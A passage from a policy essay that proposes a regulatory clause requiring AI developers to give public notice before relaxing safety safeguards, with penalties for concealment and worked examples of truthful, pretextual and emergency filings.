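The drawback is that every new safeguard would then be hard to remove. A developer with an experimental filter that might refuse too many harmless questions would hesitate to switch it on. The rule could allow trials of, say, 90 days, after which the developer could keep the filter or drop it without notice. Some companies would probably try to run one trial after another.

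Vague wording and missed thresholds need different remedies. A regulator could require developers to state their safeguards in testable terms, such as the share of suspicious conversations that staff review within an hour. It could also treat a threshold as crossed unless the developer can show otherwise, which is close to what Anthropic says it did. That would sometimes force developers to put expensive safeguards on harmless models. Outside evaluators would not remove the uncertainty about whether a threshold has been crossed, because they would face the same shortage of good tests.

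Penalties can help if they punish concealment. A developer that gives notice, waits and tells the truth should pay no fine, however unpopular its decision, while one that relaxes safeguards secretly should pay a large one. Developers then have less reason to fear making a promise, because they can retreat from it openly without being fined, although they may still lose customers and staff.

### An illustrative clause

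The following text combines these remedies. Its figures are examples, and the 30-day notice period matches the earlier calculation of how long B needs.

1. Before a developer relaxes a safeguard, it shall file a notice with the regulator. A relaxation is any step that leaves safeguards weaker than the developer has publicly said they are or will be. It includes a change in practice, a release under weaker safeguards, a wider exit clause and the lapse of a conditional promise.
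2. The notice shall identify the safeguard and give the developer's reasons, its evidence, and the date on which a manager first proposed the step. If the developer relies on a rival's conduct, it shall name the rival's model and the missing safeguard, and attach test results that an independent laboratory has reproduced. Only conduct that has already taken place counts. The notice shall not mention prices, customers or future products.
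3. The regulator shall publish the notice within one working day and send the full evidence to the rival. It shall withhold from the public any detail that would help someone cause severe harm.
4. The developer may relax the safeguard 30 days after filing. The notice expires if the developer has not acted on it within a further 14 days. A developer that withdraws or suspends a notice shall not file another on the same facts for 60 days.
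5. The notice lapses if an independent laboratory confirms that the rival's model has the safeguard, or if the rival withdraws the model. If the developer has already relaxed its own safeguard, it shall restore it within five days.
6. A developer may act at once if waiting would probably cause death, serious injury or major damage, and if it can reverse the step. Lost business does not count as damage. The developer shall inform the regulator before it acts and the public within 24 hours. It shall restore the safeguard after 14 days, unless the regulator grants a single extension of up to 14 days.
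7. A developer that relaxes a safeguard without valid notice, or makes a statement in a notice without a reasonable basis, shall restore the safeguard and pay three times what it gained or 1 percent of its annual revenue, whichever is higher.

A fine of three times the gain deters a purely commercial developer if the chance of exposure is above one in three, even if its reputation does not suffer. Regulators would find the gain hard to measure, since nobody can observe what A would have earned with its filter on. The percentage of revenue is easier to apply because regulators can look up the revenue.

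Because the clause requires test results, it works much better for claims that a rival lacks filters than for claims that security inside its offices is weak. A developer that suspected weak security could not file on those grounds until the rival let an auditor in. This will sometimes be unfair to a developer whose suspicion is correct, but the alternative is to accept accusations that nobody can check.

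### A truthful notice

Developer B releases a model on March 1 that answers dangerous questions about pathogens. Developer A finds the gap, and a laboratory finishes reproducing A's tests on March 10. A files its notice that day, so it may remove its own filter 30 days later, on April 9. B receives the evidence immediately and needs 24 days to add a filter, so it finishes on April 3. A laboratory then has six days to confirm the repair. If it does, A's notice lapses, both models have filters, and B no longer attracts customers by offering an unfiltered model.

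If B does nothing, A must decide whether to proceed. Relaxing was worth 100 over 90 days, and 39 of those days have passed, which leaves about 57. A loses 20 by preparing the justification and faces a 10 percent risk of losing another 400 if outsiders wrongly discredit its claim. Its total expected loss is therefore 60, which is more than the remaining gain, so the procedure would deter it. But an independent laboratory now supports A. If that halves the risk, the expected loss falls to 40 and A still has a net gain of 17. The laboratory's work delays A by nine days but makes the procedure usable for an honest developer, provided that people trust the laboratory.

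### A pretext

Now suppose that B's model has a working filter and A knows it. A cannot file unless a laboratory reproduces its tests, so it would need to find a careless or friendly laboratory. If it does, B receives the evidence on the first day and can ask another laboratory to test its model, which might take two weeks, well within the notice period. The notice then lapses before A has removed its own filter. A has gained nothing, so a penalty of three times its gain would be zero. The clause therefore needs the alternative of 1 percent of revenue, which is $600 million for a company with annual revenue of $60 billion.

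The clause is weaker when B really has no filter but A had decided to drop its own before B's release. A's tests are accurate, the laboratory reproduces them, and the notice is valid. A must state when a manager first proposed the change. If it gives a date a month before B's release, readers can judge its motive for themselves, but A may still go ahead. If it gives a later date, it risks the fine should an employee produce a memo showing the earlier one. Lawmakers could also forbid relaxations that a developer had planned in advance, but regulators would then have to investigate motives in every case, and the ban would punish developers for sensible contingency planning.

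### An urgent case

On Monday morning, developer A discovers that its misuse monitoring is showing some customers' conversations to strangers. It informs the regulator and switches the monitoring off. By Tuesday it has told the public that it shut down a safeguard because of a privacy fault. The regulator allows it to leave out which kinds of misuse are no longer monitored, because that information would help attackers.

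A has 14 days to repair the software, or 28 if the regulator grants the extension. If the repair takes ten days, the matter ends there. But A may notice that it is saving a lot of money without the monitoring and decide to give it up. It would then have to restore the repaired system, file an ordinary notice and run the system for thirty more days, so the emergency would have saved it no time.

The regulator would find another request harder to judge. Suppose criminals are using B's model to break into hospitals, and A wants to give defenders an unfiltered version of its own model so that they can find the weak points first. Waiting thirty days could do serious damage, but A would also gain new customers from the release. A could meet the conditions of paragraph 6 by giving access only to organisations whose identity it has checked, because it could close those accounts later, but not by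 publishing the weights. The regulator would have only a few hours to decide and mostly A's own evidence, so it might well approve the request even if the emergency was exaggerated. The unfiltered model would then be in use for two weeks, or four if the regulator made the same mistake again.
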